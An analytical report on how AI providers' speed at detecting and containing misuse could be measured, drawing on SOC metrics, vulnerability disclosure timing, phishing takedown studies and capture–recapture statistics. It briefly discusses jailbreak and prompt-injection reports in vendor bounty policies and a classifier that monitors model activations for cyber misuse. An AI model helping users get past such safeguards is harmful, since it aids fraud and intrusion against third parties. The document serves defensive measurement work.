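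### Whose machines, and whose losses

A SOC can usually inspect the attacked machines. An AI provider sees its users' prompts, the model's answers and account details, but neither the attacker's computer nor the victim's. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 banned accounts they studied had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 had used it to move around inside a network. Most of what Anthropic saw was therefore preparation, and it could date a request for malware much more easily than the malware's use. The researchers' risk score accounts for this by adding its components instead of multiplying them, so an account with clear criminal intent still scores above zero when nobody has identified a victim.

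The provider's advantage is in its records. An intruder can wipe the logs on a hacked server but can't delete the provider's record of the conversation, so a provider that has kept its records can date a campaign's requests to the second. Nelson and colleagues also note that a service provider may detect attacks sooner than any single organisation because it can compare events across customers. They are discussing outside security and cloud firms, but the same reasoning applies to an AI provider that recognises the same fraud script in twenty accounts.

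The people a provider investigates are also its customers. A SOC can naturally start timing at an intruder's first unauthorised login, but a ChatGPT user is authorised until a request crosses a line that the provider itself has drawn. Mistakes also do more harm. If a SOC isolates the wrong laptop, an employee may lose an afternoon, whereas a provider that closes the wrong business account may take down a product that thousands of people use. So a provider has good reasons to deliberate, and a very fast one may be careless. The incident-metric catalogue from FIRST, an international association of response teams, lists the ratio of true to false positives alongside response times, as DZone explains. For a provider, the nearest equivalent would be the share of bans that it later reverses.

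The losses from a slow SOC fall on its own employer, but those from a slow provider fall mostly on strangers, which weakens the commercial pressure to hurry. This also changes who is at risk when a team delays on purpose. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to balance quick recovery against the benefits of watching the attacker for longer, and warn that a deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker may break into more systems. A company that waits mainly risks its own data, whereas a provider that leaves an account open to find the rest of a scam network risks other people's savings. Waiting may still be the right choice, since banning one account could alert the others. But it lengthens the time to contain, and outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a neglected one unless the provider marks the cases in which it waited on purpose.

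### Finding out about the ones that got away

A SOC that misses a break-in often hears about it from someone else. In nearly half of Mandiant's 2025 cases, an outside party told the victim. Banks, police forces and security firms find stolen data and trace it back. Ransomware attackers also contact victims to demand payment, and they were the ones who told the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. Outside reporting is far from complete. A few intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year, and Mandiant can only count those that somebody eventually discovered.

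AI providers rarely hear from outsiders about misuse they missed. Scammers don't announce themselves to the provider, as ransomware groups do to their victims. The victim of a romance scam sees a dating profile and can't tell whether a model translated the messages, or which one. A company that finds malware on its servers usually can't tell who or what wrote it. Outsiders do send tips, as WhatsApp did about the Cambodian network, but only when they can connect the harm to a particular AI service. A provider may never learn of a campaign it missed, so its average time to detect covers only the campaigns it caught, which creates statistical problems.

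### What a provider could borrow

| SOC measure | Use for an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Time to detect, or dwell time | Usable for campaigns the provider found, as a median with the slowest cases alongside, split by type of campaign and by who noticed first |
| Time to respond, ending in containment | Carries over almost unchanged if the clock starts at detection |
| Time to repair, remediate or recover | No real counterpart, since the victims do most of this work |
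| Breakout time | Useful only as a deadline, for example whether containment came before the first known victim |

Nelson and colleagues write that teams shouldn't handle incidents in the order they arrive, because some matter far more than others. A well-run team will therefore let minor cases wait, which may make its average time over all cases look poor. A target for only the most serious incidents avoids this problem. GitLab, which makes software for developers, says in *Incident Metrics* that it aims to mitigate more than 80% of incidents in its two most serious classes within 30 minutes. A provider could likewise publish the share of its most serious campaigns that it contained within, say, 24 hours of detection.

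Such a share is much steadier than a mean, because a 91-day case counts as only one miss. With 100 cases, its chance error is at most five percentage points, so 100 cases at each of two providers would usually be enough to tell a share of 80% from one of 60%. The share doesn't show how late the misses were. GitLab addresses this by also counting incidents that take over an hour to mitigate, and it wants to bring that count towards zero. The providers would also have to agree on what counts as serious, or each could pick the definition that suited it.

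GitLab also aims to detect more than 80% of its serious incidents internally. An AI provider could easily calculate the same share, but it would mean something different. When GitLab's service breaks, its customers notice, so a high internal share suggests that GitLab detected the problems before they did. An AI provider might find 95% of its known campaigns itself merely because hardly anyone else can find them.

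Mandiant recommends a check that avoids this problem. It advises companies to have specialists imitate real attackers and to time how long the security team takes to detect and respond. The testers know exactly when they started and whether anyone noticed.

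## Clocks that outsiders start: disclosure programmes and takedown studies

Like testers who imitate an attack, people who report a problem to a company have their own record of the start date. If a researcher tells a software maker about a flaw on 1 March and the fix comes out on 20 April, the researcher knows the fix took 50 days. The company may argue that the report was unclear, but it can't change the date the report was made.

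Outsiders have no such date for most AI misuse. For the espionage campaign of September 2025, Anthropic is their only source for when the misuse began and when the company detected it. Outsiders have been timing companies for longer in software security and in takedown work, which means getting harmful web pages and domains removed.

### Project Zero's deadline

Someone who finds a security flaw in someone else's software could publish it at once, which would help attackers, or tell only the vendor, which might then do nothing for years. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual compromise. The finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details.

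Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets the same deadline for every vendor. From 2021, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, gave users up to 30 more days to install the fix. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero was ending the extra 30 days. It now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, fixed or not. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich's reason is that language models help attackers find flaws faster and work out an attack from a patch almost as soon as the patch appears.

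Vendors have little room to negotiate deadlines. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in twelve years, and sets a shorter limit of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

The team also announces each report soon after sending it, a practice that Willis (2025) introduced as a trial. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the date, but gives no technical details. For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists a flaw in Apple's macOS, reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Because the entry appears before anyone knows the outcome, nobody can later drop the slow cases unnoticed. An AI provider can leave slow cases out of its threat report, since it chooses which campaigns to describe after it has dealt with them.

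The end date is harder to determine. Silvanovich writes that the team often contacted a vendor several times about a single report before they agreed on whether the flaw was fixed, particularly when the code was not public and did not run on users' machines. Most of an AI service is code of that kind. Project Zero will still track fixes, but its publication date no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed.

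Even an undisputed fix may not protect anyone yet, because a chip maker can finish it months before phone makers pass it on to their customers. An early version of Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), therefore had one column for the days until the vendor reported a fix and another for when the first user's device received it.

### What the vendor fix times show

Project Zero has used its records to compare companies by name. Schoen (2022) analysed flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021, when vendors had 90 days to fix them, plus a possible 14-day grace period.

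| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Average days to fix | Fixed after the deadline and grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 4 |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 1 |
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 4 |
| All vendors, including others | 346 | 61 | 18 |

These averages are probably steadier than most incident averages, because the deadline leaves few very long cases to distort them. Vendors completed about 95% of the fixes within 104 days. The table also leaves out few flaws, since of the 376 reported, vendors had declined to fix 14 and had yet to fix 11.

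The companies are still hard to compare. Google averaged 44 days overall and Apple 69, but on phones the averages were 72 days for Google's Pixel and 70 for Apple's iOS, though the Pixel figure is based on only six flaws. Much of Google's apparent lead comes from which products Project Zero happened to find flaws in. Differences in the kinds of cases each AI provider handles would distort a ranking of providers in the same way.

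For web browsers, Schoen could also see where the time went, because the code is public and shows when a developer added each repair.

| Browser | Flaws | Days from report to public repair | Days from repair to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

WebKit's developers wrote fixes faster than Firefox's did, and nearly all of WebKit's delay came from releasing them. The total times alone would have suggested that WebKit's engineers were slow. Similarly, a long exposure time at an AI provider could come from weak classifiers, a long review queue or a cautious approach to bans, and an outsider who knows only the total can't tell which.

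Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the team's researchers choose their own targets, so a change in the averages may reflect those choices. Project Zero also belongs to Google, one of the companies in the table, although Schoen says the team treats Chrome as an outside researcher would.

Vendors know Project Zero will publish, so they may handle its reports faster than others. Some vendors told the team that a very strict deadline would push them to fix the flaws it reported ahead of more serious ones. The table therefore shows how fast these companies move when an outsider is timing them, and they could handle an unknown researcher's report much more slowly.

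HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive and pay for reports, publishes timings on a much larger scale. Many programme pages show average times to first response, triage (deciding whether a report is valid), payment and resolution. The platform logs each submission, so the company can't choose the start date, but its staff decide when to reply and when to mark a report resolved. A first response may only acknowledge the report. The averages also depend on which reports arrive, since a programme that attracts many trivial ones may close them quickly.

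### Skill and luck

The time taken to fix a vulnerability can be a poor guide to harm, because attackers may exploit it before even a fast fix arrives, or never exploit it at all. In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, Householder and Spring (2022) therefore modelled the order of events to work out how often good orders, such as a fix arriving before an attack, would occur by chance. They developed the model at CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates disclosures between finders and vendors.

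The model has six events:

- the vendor learns of the flaw
- a fix is ready
- users have the fix
- the public learns of the flaw
- an exploit, meaning a working method of attack, becomes public
- attacks begin

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists 70 possible orders for six events in vulnerability disclosure. Six events can be arranged in 720 ways, but many are impossible here, since a vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist. The paper rules out others by assuming that vendors learn at once of anything public and that a public exploit immediately reveals the flaw.

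To represent luck, the model treats every event that could come next as equally likely. At the start there are four: the vendor learns of the flaw, the public learns of it, an exploit appears or an attack begins. The vendor learns of the flaw before any attack unless the attack comes first, so luck alone produces this order in 75% of cases. Once the vendor knows, a fix and an attack are equally likely to come first, so the fix precedes any attack in half of those cases, or 37.5% overall. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* gives these luck-only probabilities for every pair of events.

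The skill score measures how far a vendor has got from the chance figure towards perfection:

skill = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

Suppose a vendor had 20 flaws and had a fix ready before any attack for 15 of them. Its observed share is 75% and the share expected by luck is 37.5%, so its score is (0.75 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.6. With only 5 of the 20, it would score −0.2, which is worse than luck. The score depends heavily on the chance share, which differs between outcomes. A vendor that knew about 75% of its flaws before attackers used them would score zero, because luck would do as well. Luck alone would get fixes to users before the public knew of the flaw in only 3.7% of cases, so a vendor that did this half the time would score 0.48.

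CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the model to 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. For 2,655 of them (98.6%), Microsoft had the fix ready before any known attack. The page gives the skill score as 0.986, but that is the raw share. The formula gives 0.977, which also suggests near-perfect performance.

Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) found a much lower score in *The CVE Wayback Machine*. For two years they recorded unsolicited traffic to about five million internet addresses on Amazon's cloud, and found attacks on 63 newly published flaws. A defence was ready before the first attack in 56% of cases, which gives a skill score of 0.29.

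The two studies measure different things. Every flaw in Pauley and colleagues' data had attracted attacks, whereas the Microsoft data counts a flaw that nobody attacked as a success, however long the fix took. Pauley and colleagues also lacked dates for the software patches, so they dated each fix by when Cisco released a rule to detect the attack. Some vendors may have released a patch sooner. The lower score in their study is therefore weak evidence that other vendors perform worse than Microsoft.

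CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* says that its baseline's assumption of equally likely events can't readily be tested, and cites a Cyentia Institute finding that only about 5% of catalogued flaws are both present in organisations' systems and known to be exploited. If so, even an unskilled team could get fixes to users before attacks in about 95% of cases. The page suggests comparing teams with the average team, which would require the dates of all six events for many flaws.

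The order of events also doesn't show how far apart they were. Pauley and colleagues found that when attacks came before defences, it was often by only a few days, but in the model this is the same failure as a gap of a year. When they also counted individual attacks, they found that the defences already available could have stopped 95% of the traffic, because most of it arrived well after the first attempt.

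This approach is attractive for AI misuse because investigators can know the order of events without knowing the exact dates. They might never establish which day a scam network first broke the rules, but they may well know whether the provider opened a case before or after an outsider sent a tip. The share of campaigns in which the provider was first would be easy to calculate. But, like the Microsoft data, it would count every case that no outsider noticed as a success, and nobody has an estimate of how often the provider would be first by chance.

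### Phishing pages, domains and malware hosts

A phishing page imitates a bank or other trusted site to steal passwords. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a way to time such attacks from the first victim onwards. Many phishing pages load pictures or other files from the real company's website, so each time a victim opens one, the company's server records a request that includes the fake page's address. Working with a company that phishers often impersonated, the researchers tracked these requests for a year and counted 4.8 million victims' visits.

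The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing services detected it about nine hours after the first visit, and warnings in web browsers took about seven more hours to reach full effect. A team that took a day after detection to remove each page would, on average, remove it after the last victim had visited. A small group of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, so these averages are weak evidence about the attacks that did most of the damage.

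Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring true exposure time, because it starts the clock at the first visit by a victim, however late anyone reported the page. The method works only for pages that load files from the real site. Phishers who copy the images instead leave no such trace, and they may be more careful than the others.

Other projects start timing when abuse is reported. The NetBeacon Institute, which works against domain abuse, compares registrars, the companies that sell domain names. Its measurement project takes domains from public lists of phishing and malware, checks whether the harmful content is gone, and publishes the share of each registrar's domains that were mitigated and the median time to mitigation.

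The median response time has to be read together with the share of reported domains dealt with. Suppose one registrar deals with 95 of 100 reported domains in a median of two days, while another deals with 40 of 100 in a median of six hours and ignores the rest. If the median covers only the domains they dealt with, the second registrar looks eight times as fast, even though it left 60 harmful domains online. An AI provider could look fast for the same reason if it calculated its median time to contain from completed cases only.

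URLhaus, run by the Swiss project abuse.ch, does similar work on the networks that host malware. Volunteers submit web addresses from which malware can be downloaded, and URLhaus reports each address to the hosting network and checks how long it stays online. In January 2019, abuse.ch put the average time online at about eight and a half days, with some large Chinese networks taking more than a month to act. An address can also appear to go offline without the host acting, because criminals move their files and some sites hide malware from visitors that look like automated checkers. With thousands of addresses, these errors may matter little when comparing networks, unless criminals behave differently on different networks.

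### What AI misuse lacks

These methods depend on something harmful that outsiders can see, a date they can establish without the company, and an ending they can observe.

| Method | What outsiders can see | Source of the start date | Sign that it is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | A flaw in software they can test | The team's own report | A patch, though vendors may dispute what counts |
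| HackerOne | Usually nothing until the company agrees to publish | The platform's log | The company marks the report resolved |
| Oest and colleagues | A phishing page | The real company's server logs | Victims stop arriving |
| NetBeacon | A domain on a public list | The listing | The harmful content is gone |
| URLhaus | An address that serves malware | A volunteer's submission | The address stops serving it |
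| A tip about AI misuse | The resulting scam, post or malware, but not the prompts | The sender's records | Nothing, unless the provider confirms it |

The most serious gap is that outsiders can't see the misuse itself. A phishing page's address shows which company hosts it, but a scam message doesn't show which model, if any, wrote it. Even someone who guesses the model correctly can report only the harm, because the evidence of misuse is in a conversation that only the user and the provider can read.

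Dated reports exist. WhatsApp, for example, presumably knows the day it sent OpenAI its lead about the Cambodian scam network, and EU law already sets timing duties for some notices. But measuring from a tip leaves out any earlier misuse, and NetBeacon's and URLhaus's figures have the same gap. Only the phishing study covered the period before a report.

Outsiders also can't see when a ban happens, because no page goes offline when OpenAI bans an account. WhatsApp might notice that the scammers have stopped sending messages, but they could have switched to another model, taken a break or moved to Telegram. Continued activity doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to act either, since the scammers may be writing their messages some other way. Whoever sent the tip needs the provider to confirm the ban, which gives the provider control over the end date.

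Some misuse is easier for outsiders to observe. Certain services let users publish customised chatbots, so an outsider can find one built to write scam messages, report it and see when it disappears. Exposed API keys are only partly observable. Anyone can see a key that a developer has left in public code, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's September 2026 report did, and can record when they warned the provider. But checking whether the key still works means using someone else's credentials without permission. For ordinary accounts, an outsider can know when a campaign started only by running it themselves as an authorised, harmless test.

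### Whether AI vendors accept reports of abuse

Even a well-informed outsider needs somewhere to send a report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, from makers of large models to companies that sell data analysis tools. They found no reporting channel at 96 (36%). About 40% paid for valid reports through a bug bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and most of the rest offered only a contact address.

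Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in these policies. Whether they accepted a report depended largely on how closely the problem resembled an ordinary software flaw.

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (getting past a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
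| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

Of all the vendors, 5% accepted reports about content safety problems, such as toxic or misleading output, although these made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined. The reason given in Google's policy is that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", and the reason in OpenAI's is that problems with a model's behaviour can't be fixed directly the way a single bug can. Several companies that exclude these problems from their main programme accept reports of them elsewhere. Google has a separate programme for abuse risks, and OpenAI directs people to another channel, which doesn't pay for reports.

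These shares may already be out of date, because Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and companies were changing their policies quickly. At least twenty companies made AI-related changes in 2024, and more than fifteen did in the first eight months of 2025.

A more basic limit is that these programmes cover what a model or product can be made to do. A report that a certain prompt gets Claude to write ransomware fits such a programme, at least at some vendors, but a report that a gang is using Claude this way generally belongs with the provider's abuse team. Piao and colleagues didn't study that route, so their 5% isn't the share of vendors that accept tips about abusive users.

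Policies that mention AI were also more likely to give a timeline for responding to reports of flaws (65%, compared with 31% of other policies). OpenAI sets no timeframe for reviewing reports from its users. A researcher who reports a bug may therefore get a firmer commitment on response time than a fraud victim who reports a scammer.

Jailbreak reports come closest to meeting the conditions for an outside measurement. The researcher has the prompt, knows when the provider received it, and can retry it each week if the programme's rules allow. Anthropic has run a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, so this comparison could start from reports that some providers already invite. However, it would measure how fast a provider repairs its safeguards, and a provider that does this quickly could still take months to notice a fraud ring.

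The end date would need a rule as well. Meta excludes some AI problems because they can't be reproduced consistently, and a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. If a jailbreak worked on eight of ten attempts before the report and on one of ten afterwards, the researcher and the vendor could reasonably disagree about whether it was fixed. Before the first report was submitted, they would have to agree on how many attempts to run and how many could succeed for the jailbreak to still count as fixed.

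## Why the average time to detect can mislead

An average time to detect leaves out every campaign that the provider missed, which can reverse a comparison between providers. A provider that never finds its difficult campaigns can report a shorter average than one that finds them after a long delay.

### Two providers with 100 campaigns each

Suppose 100 campaigns begin at provider A and another 100, equally hard to spot, begin at provider B. A catches 40 after one day and misses the other 60. B also catches 40 after one day, then catches 50 more after 30 days and misses 10.

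| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught after 1 day | 40 | 40 |
| Caught after 30 days | 0 | 50 |
| Never caught | 60 | 10 |
| Median time to detect, detected cases only | 1 day | 30 days |
| Mean time to detect, detected cases only | 1 day | 17 days |
| Share of all campaigns caught within 30 days | 40% | 90% |

B is never slower than A on campaigns of the same difficulty. A's median looks better only because it excludes the 50 campaigns that A missed and B took a month to find. If B had missed them too, its median would also be one day.

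The median can also drop sharply when a provider misses more campaigns. If B had found 39 of the slower campaigns instead of 50, just over half of its detected cases would have taken one day, and its median would fall from 30 days to 1. Its mean would fall less, from 17 days to 15, but it would still improve because B missed more.

Phishing researchers have long had to choose between the mean and the median. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton found that phishing sites lasted a mean of 62 hours but a median of only 20, because some sites stayed up far longer than the rest. Long-lived sites were still dangerous, according to Light Blue Touchpaper (2009), a blog by security researchers. It reported that fraudsters were still sending fresh spam for 75% of the phishing sites alive after a week and about 60% of those alive after a month.

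Unlike the mean, the median can include the misuse campaigns a provider missed, if an analyst can estimate how many there were. The mean would require their durations, which are unknown, but the median only requires ranking them as slower than every detected campaign. Over all 100 campaigns, B's median is then 30 days, while A has no median because it never found more than half. Comparing the providers this way correctly places B ahead of A.

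Similarly, the companies that banks hire to remove phishing sites thought they removed them within a few hours, but Moore and Clayton measured average lifetimes of a few days. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* gives part of the explanation. The companies didn't share their lists, so one might know about a fake bank site while the company responsible for removing it did not. Sites that the responsible company never learned of lasted about five days longer, and those it learned of late lasted about two days longer. Moore and Clayton noticed this because they received lists from several companies, whereas a company looking only at its own list would have had no reason to doubt its figure.

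### Unfinished cases and invisible ones

Statisticians have a standard tool for durations that are still running, the Kaplan–Meier survival curve. It works well for time to contain. Suppose a provider has opened ten cases. It contained four on day 2, one on day 20 and two on day 40. The other three are only five days old and still open. Nobody knows how long those three will take, but they have already lasted five days, and the curve uses that information:

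- On day 2, four of the ten cases close, so 60% remain open.
- After day 5, the three recent cases leave the calculation, because nobody has observed them for longer.
- On day 20, one of the three cases still under observation closes. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the estimate is that 60% of cases are contained within 20 days.

Simply dropping the three open cases would give five out of seven, or 71%, which is too favourable.

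The three open cases are right-censored, meaning the provider knows when they started and that they haven't finished. Missed campaigns are absent from the data because of right truncation, in which a case is recorded only once its end point has happened. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from censoring. Researchers usually learn of an infection only after symptoms appear, so early data leave out patients with long incubation periods. Similarly, a provider learns that a campaign began only when it detects the campaign.

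A Kaplan–Meier curve for A's time to detect would therefore show A catching every campaign within a day, because it caught all 40 campaigns in its data that quickly. The curve would correctly level off at 40% if an analyst entered the other 60 campaigns as still undetected, but A would have to learn from another source that those 60 exist.

Truncation can distort an average even when every case is eventually detected. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) analysed 65 early COVID-19 cases. The estimated average incubation period was 3.49 days before correcting for truncation and 4.69 days afterwards, about a third longer.

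A modified curve can correct for campaigns that are too recent to have been found. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describe a version of Kaplan–Meier that counts backwards from the end point. It recovers the pattern of delays among cases that the data could have included, but not the share of cases with longer delays. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs this calculation:

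share of all campaigns found within t days = share of detected campaigns found within t days × share of all campaigns ever detected

Provider A detected 40% of its campaigns, all within one day. Provider B detected 90% of its campaigns, 44% of them within one day, so it also caught about 40% of all its campaigns within a day. This correction shows that the two are equally fast on easy campaigns, but it is possible only because the share detected is known in this invented example.

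Fitting a smooth curve to the known delays and extending it doesn't solve the problem. Seaman and colleagues show that a curve can fit the observed delays perfectly whatever the share of unseen cases. They also warn that some patients may belong to a separate group with much longer delays. Skilled attackers who avoid everything a classifier flags could form such a group, and we could infer little about their detection times from those of clumsy scammers.

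Deleting records early can permanently keep some campaigns out of the data. For example, a provider that deletes records after 30 days probably won't discover a campaign that stopped two months ago.

### Estimating how many the provider missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then checking how many in a second catch have marks. The same reasoning, called capture–recapture, works with two lists of misuse campaigns. The simplest version is the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

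N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a provider finds 60 misuse campaigns, outsiders find 20 that used the same provider, and 12 are on both lists. The provider found 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all campaigns, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 68, so neither the provider nor the outsiders found about 32 campaigns.

Public health researchers use the method to evaluate detection systems. Doctors watch for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs, because polio can cause it. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* estimated that routine phone surveillance in the Marche region of Italy had found only 14% of cases.

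Small lists give imprecise estimates. With 20 outside cases, the 60% has a margin of about 20 percentage points either way, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 150. The estimate is even less reliable when few campaigns appear on both lists. If only two did, the formula would give 600, and a third match would reduce that to 400. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* found too little overlap among three patient registers to estimate accurately how many patients they had missed.

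The lists also have to count the same thing. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two phishing reports over 80 days. Together they covered about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses involved in phishing, but only about 40% of the scams. Similarly, a provider that is good at spotting large networks but poor at spotting small ones could have found most of the abusive accounts on its service but only a minority of the campaigns.

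Matching the lists is harder for campaigns than for patients. A security firm may know a group by its malware, while the provider knows it by its accounts and prompts. If analysts failed to match four of the 12 shared campaigns, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150 and the provider would look worse than it is. Outside cases that used a different company's model, or an open-weight model on a private machine, also inflate the estimate. If five of the outsiders' 20 cases were of this kind, the correct estimate would be 60 × 15 / 12, or 75.

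The estimate is too low, which favours the provider, when some campaigns are easier for everyone to find. Suppose half of 100 campaigns are noisy and half are careful. The provider finds 80% of the noisy ones and 20% of the careful ones, and outsiders independently find 40% and 10%. On average, the provider finds 50 campaigns, outsiders find 25, and 17 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 74, so it misses about a quarter of the campaigns, nearly all of them careful.

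Such errors may not be visible in the estimate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to count AI agents' actions when every log was incomplete. The method worked well under the right conditions. But when several logs lost the same records, or when the matching was inexact, the estimated range often excluded the true count, and nothing in the output showed this.

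### When tips connect the two lists

The formula works only if being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. Tips break that condition. Suppose the outsiders in the example tell the provider about six of the eight campaigns it had missed. The provider opens cases on all six, so it now has 66 campaigns, 18 of them also on the outsiders' list. The estimate becomes 66 × 20 / 18, or about 73, although there are still 100 campaigns. The provider therefore appears to have caught 90% of campaigns, when it has caught 60% on its own and 66% with the tips.

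Information passing the other way causes the same error. If the provider had shared 30 of its own cases with the outsiders, who added them to their list, the overlap would rise to 42 and the estimate would fall to about 71. Providers should share intelligence, but sharing more will make a provider appear to miss fewer cases.

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and compare them to fish that a researcher nets, sets aside and then counts in the second catch. They advise recording where each case came from and removing referred cases from the list that received them. Removing the six tips from the provider's list restores the estimate of 100. But the provider might have found some of the tipped campaigns by itself a week later, and removing those would make its detection look too weak.

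More lists don't necessarily help. Jones and colleagues studied heroin and crack cocaine users in England using records of drug treatment, arrests and probation. The three lists named 192,551 people, and the authorities often referred people from one service to another. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model picked 927,000, which experts considered impossible. Researchers have to base the choice on knowledge of how the agencies refer people, because they can't make it from the data alone.

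### Other ways to look for undetected misuse

The most useful outside cases are those that nobody has told the provider about. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* mentions two investigations that could supply them. Gambit Security gained access to an attacker's private servers and found the attacker's instructions to Claude Code. Check Point Research monitored the infrastructure behind the VoidLink malware and reconstructed how its developer had used AI. Both cases began with evidence from attackers' machines, so an analyst could check whether the provider had already noticed the same activity. But attackers who leave their servers exposed may also be easier for the provider to catch.

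Providers can also look for missed campaigns by checking accounts at random. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) addressed a similar problem, since nobody could manually review every suspected break-in among billions of accounts. It estimated the total number of compromised accounts by combining the cases specialists had reviewed with a random sample of all accounts.

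Suppose an AI provider's staff examine 20,000 accounts chosen at random from 10 million and find three that belong to previously unknown misuse campaigns. That implies about 1,500 such accounts in total, but because the estimate rests on only three accounts, the real number could easily be as low as 300 or as high as 4,400. The staff would also have to read many innocent people's conversations, and they could count only the misuse they recognise.

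Laboratory testers can tell what a detector missed because they already know which passages are harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. This is good evidence that the classifier misses fewer passages of that kind, but a provider using it might not catch 93% of campaigns, since the test passages came from automated attacks and from vendors, and real attackers may behave differently.

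### Growth and late discoveries

Even if a provider eventually detects every campaign, its average time to detect depends on when it is calculated. Suppose a provider always detects half of its campaigns after 10 days and the other half after 60. A report written on 1 July about campaigns that began on 1 June would include only the faster half, so its average would be 10 days. A report on the same campaigns in August would give an average of 35 days.

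Sorting cases by the month of detection avoids that problem, but it makes the provider look faster when misuse is growing. If the number of new campaigns doubles every 50 days, the quick cases detected this month outnumber the slow ones two to one, because the slow ones began 50 days earlier, when half as many campaigns were starting. The average is then about 27 days. If the number of new campaigns halves every 50 days instead, the average is about 43 days, even though the provider's speed is the same.

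Charniga and colleagues therefore recommend grouping cases by when they began, correcting for incomplete counts in recent periods, and reporting the spread of delays as well as the average. A provider's old figures will then change as it finds more campaigns from past periods. Suppose that by July it knows of 50 campaigns that began between January and March. It detected 40 of them within 30 days, so it reports 80%. In October it runs a better classifier over saved records and finds 30 more from the same months. The share detected within 30 days falls to 50%, even though the provider's detection has improved.

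Disease registers have similar delays. *Modeling delay to diagnosis for Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* estimates how many patients are missing from a register because doctors haven't diagnosed them yet. A provider could publish a similar estimate of the campaigns it hasn't detected yet. Or it could at least compare quarters using the figures it had at the same point after each one, such as one year after the quarter ended, and leave the earlier figures visible. This still wouldn't make two providers comparable if only one of them searches its old records, because the other will have little to revise.

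### Easy cases, hard cases and severity

Two providers can be hard to compare even when both find every campaign, because they face different mixes of misuse. In this example, provider D detects both kinds of misuse faster than provider C.

| | Provider C | Provider D |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 90 cases, 4 days each | 50 cases, 2 days each |
| Break-ins by skilled hackers | 10 cases, 60 days each | 50 cases, 40 days each |
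| Average over all cases | 9.6 days | 21 days |
| Average if 70% were scams and 30% break-ins | 20.8 days | 13.4 days |

D's overall average is more than twice as long because half of its cases are break-ins. With the same mix of cases for both providers, as in the last row, D is faster. This adjustment needs enough cases of each kind, because averages are already noisy and small groups make them noisier. It also can't correct for differences within a category, such as one provider attracting more skilled scammers.

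Cases from threat reports are a particularly poor basis for an average. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as notable and novel rather than typical. Their detection times could be much longer than usual because the attackers were skilled, or shorter because the provider gave them special attention.

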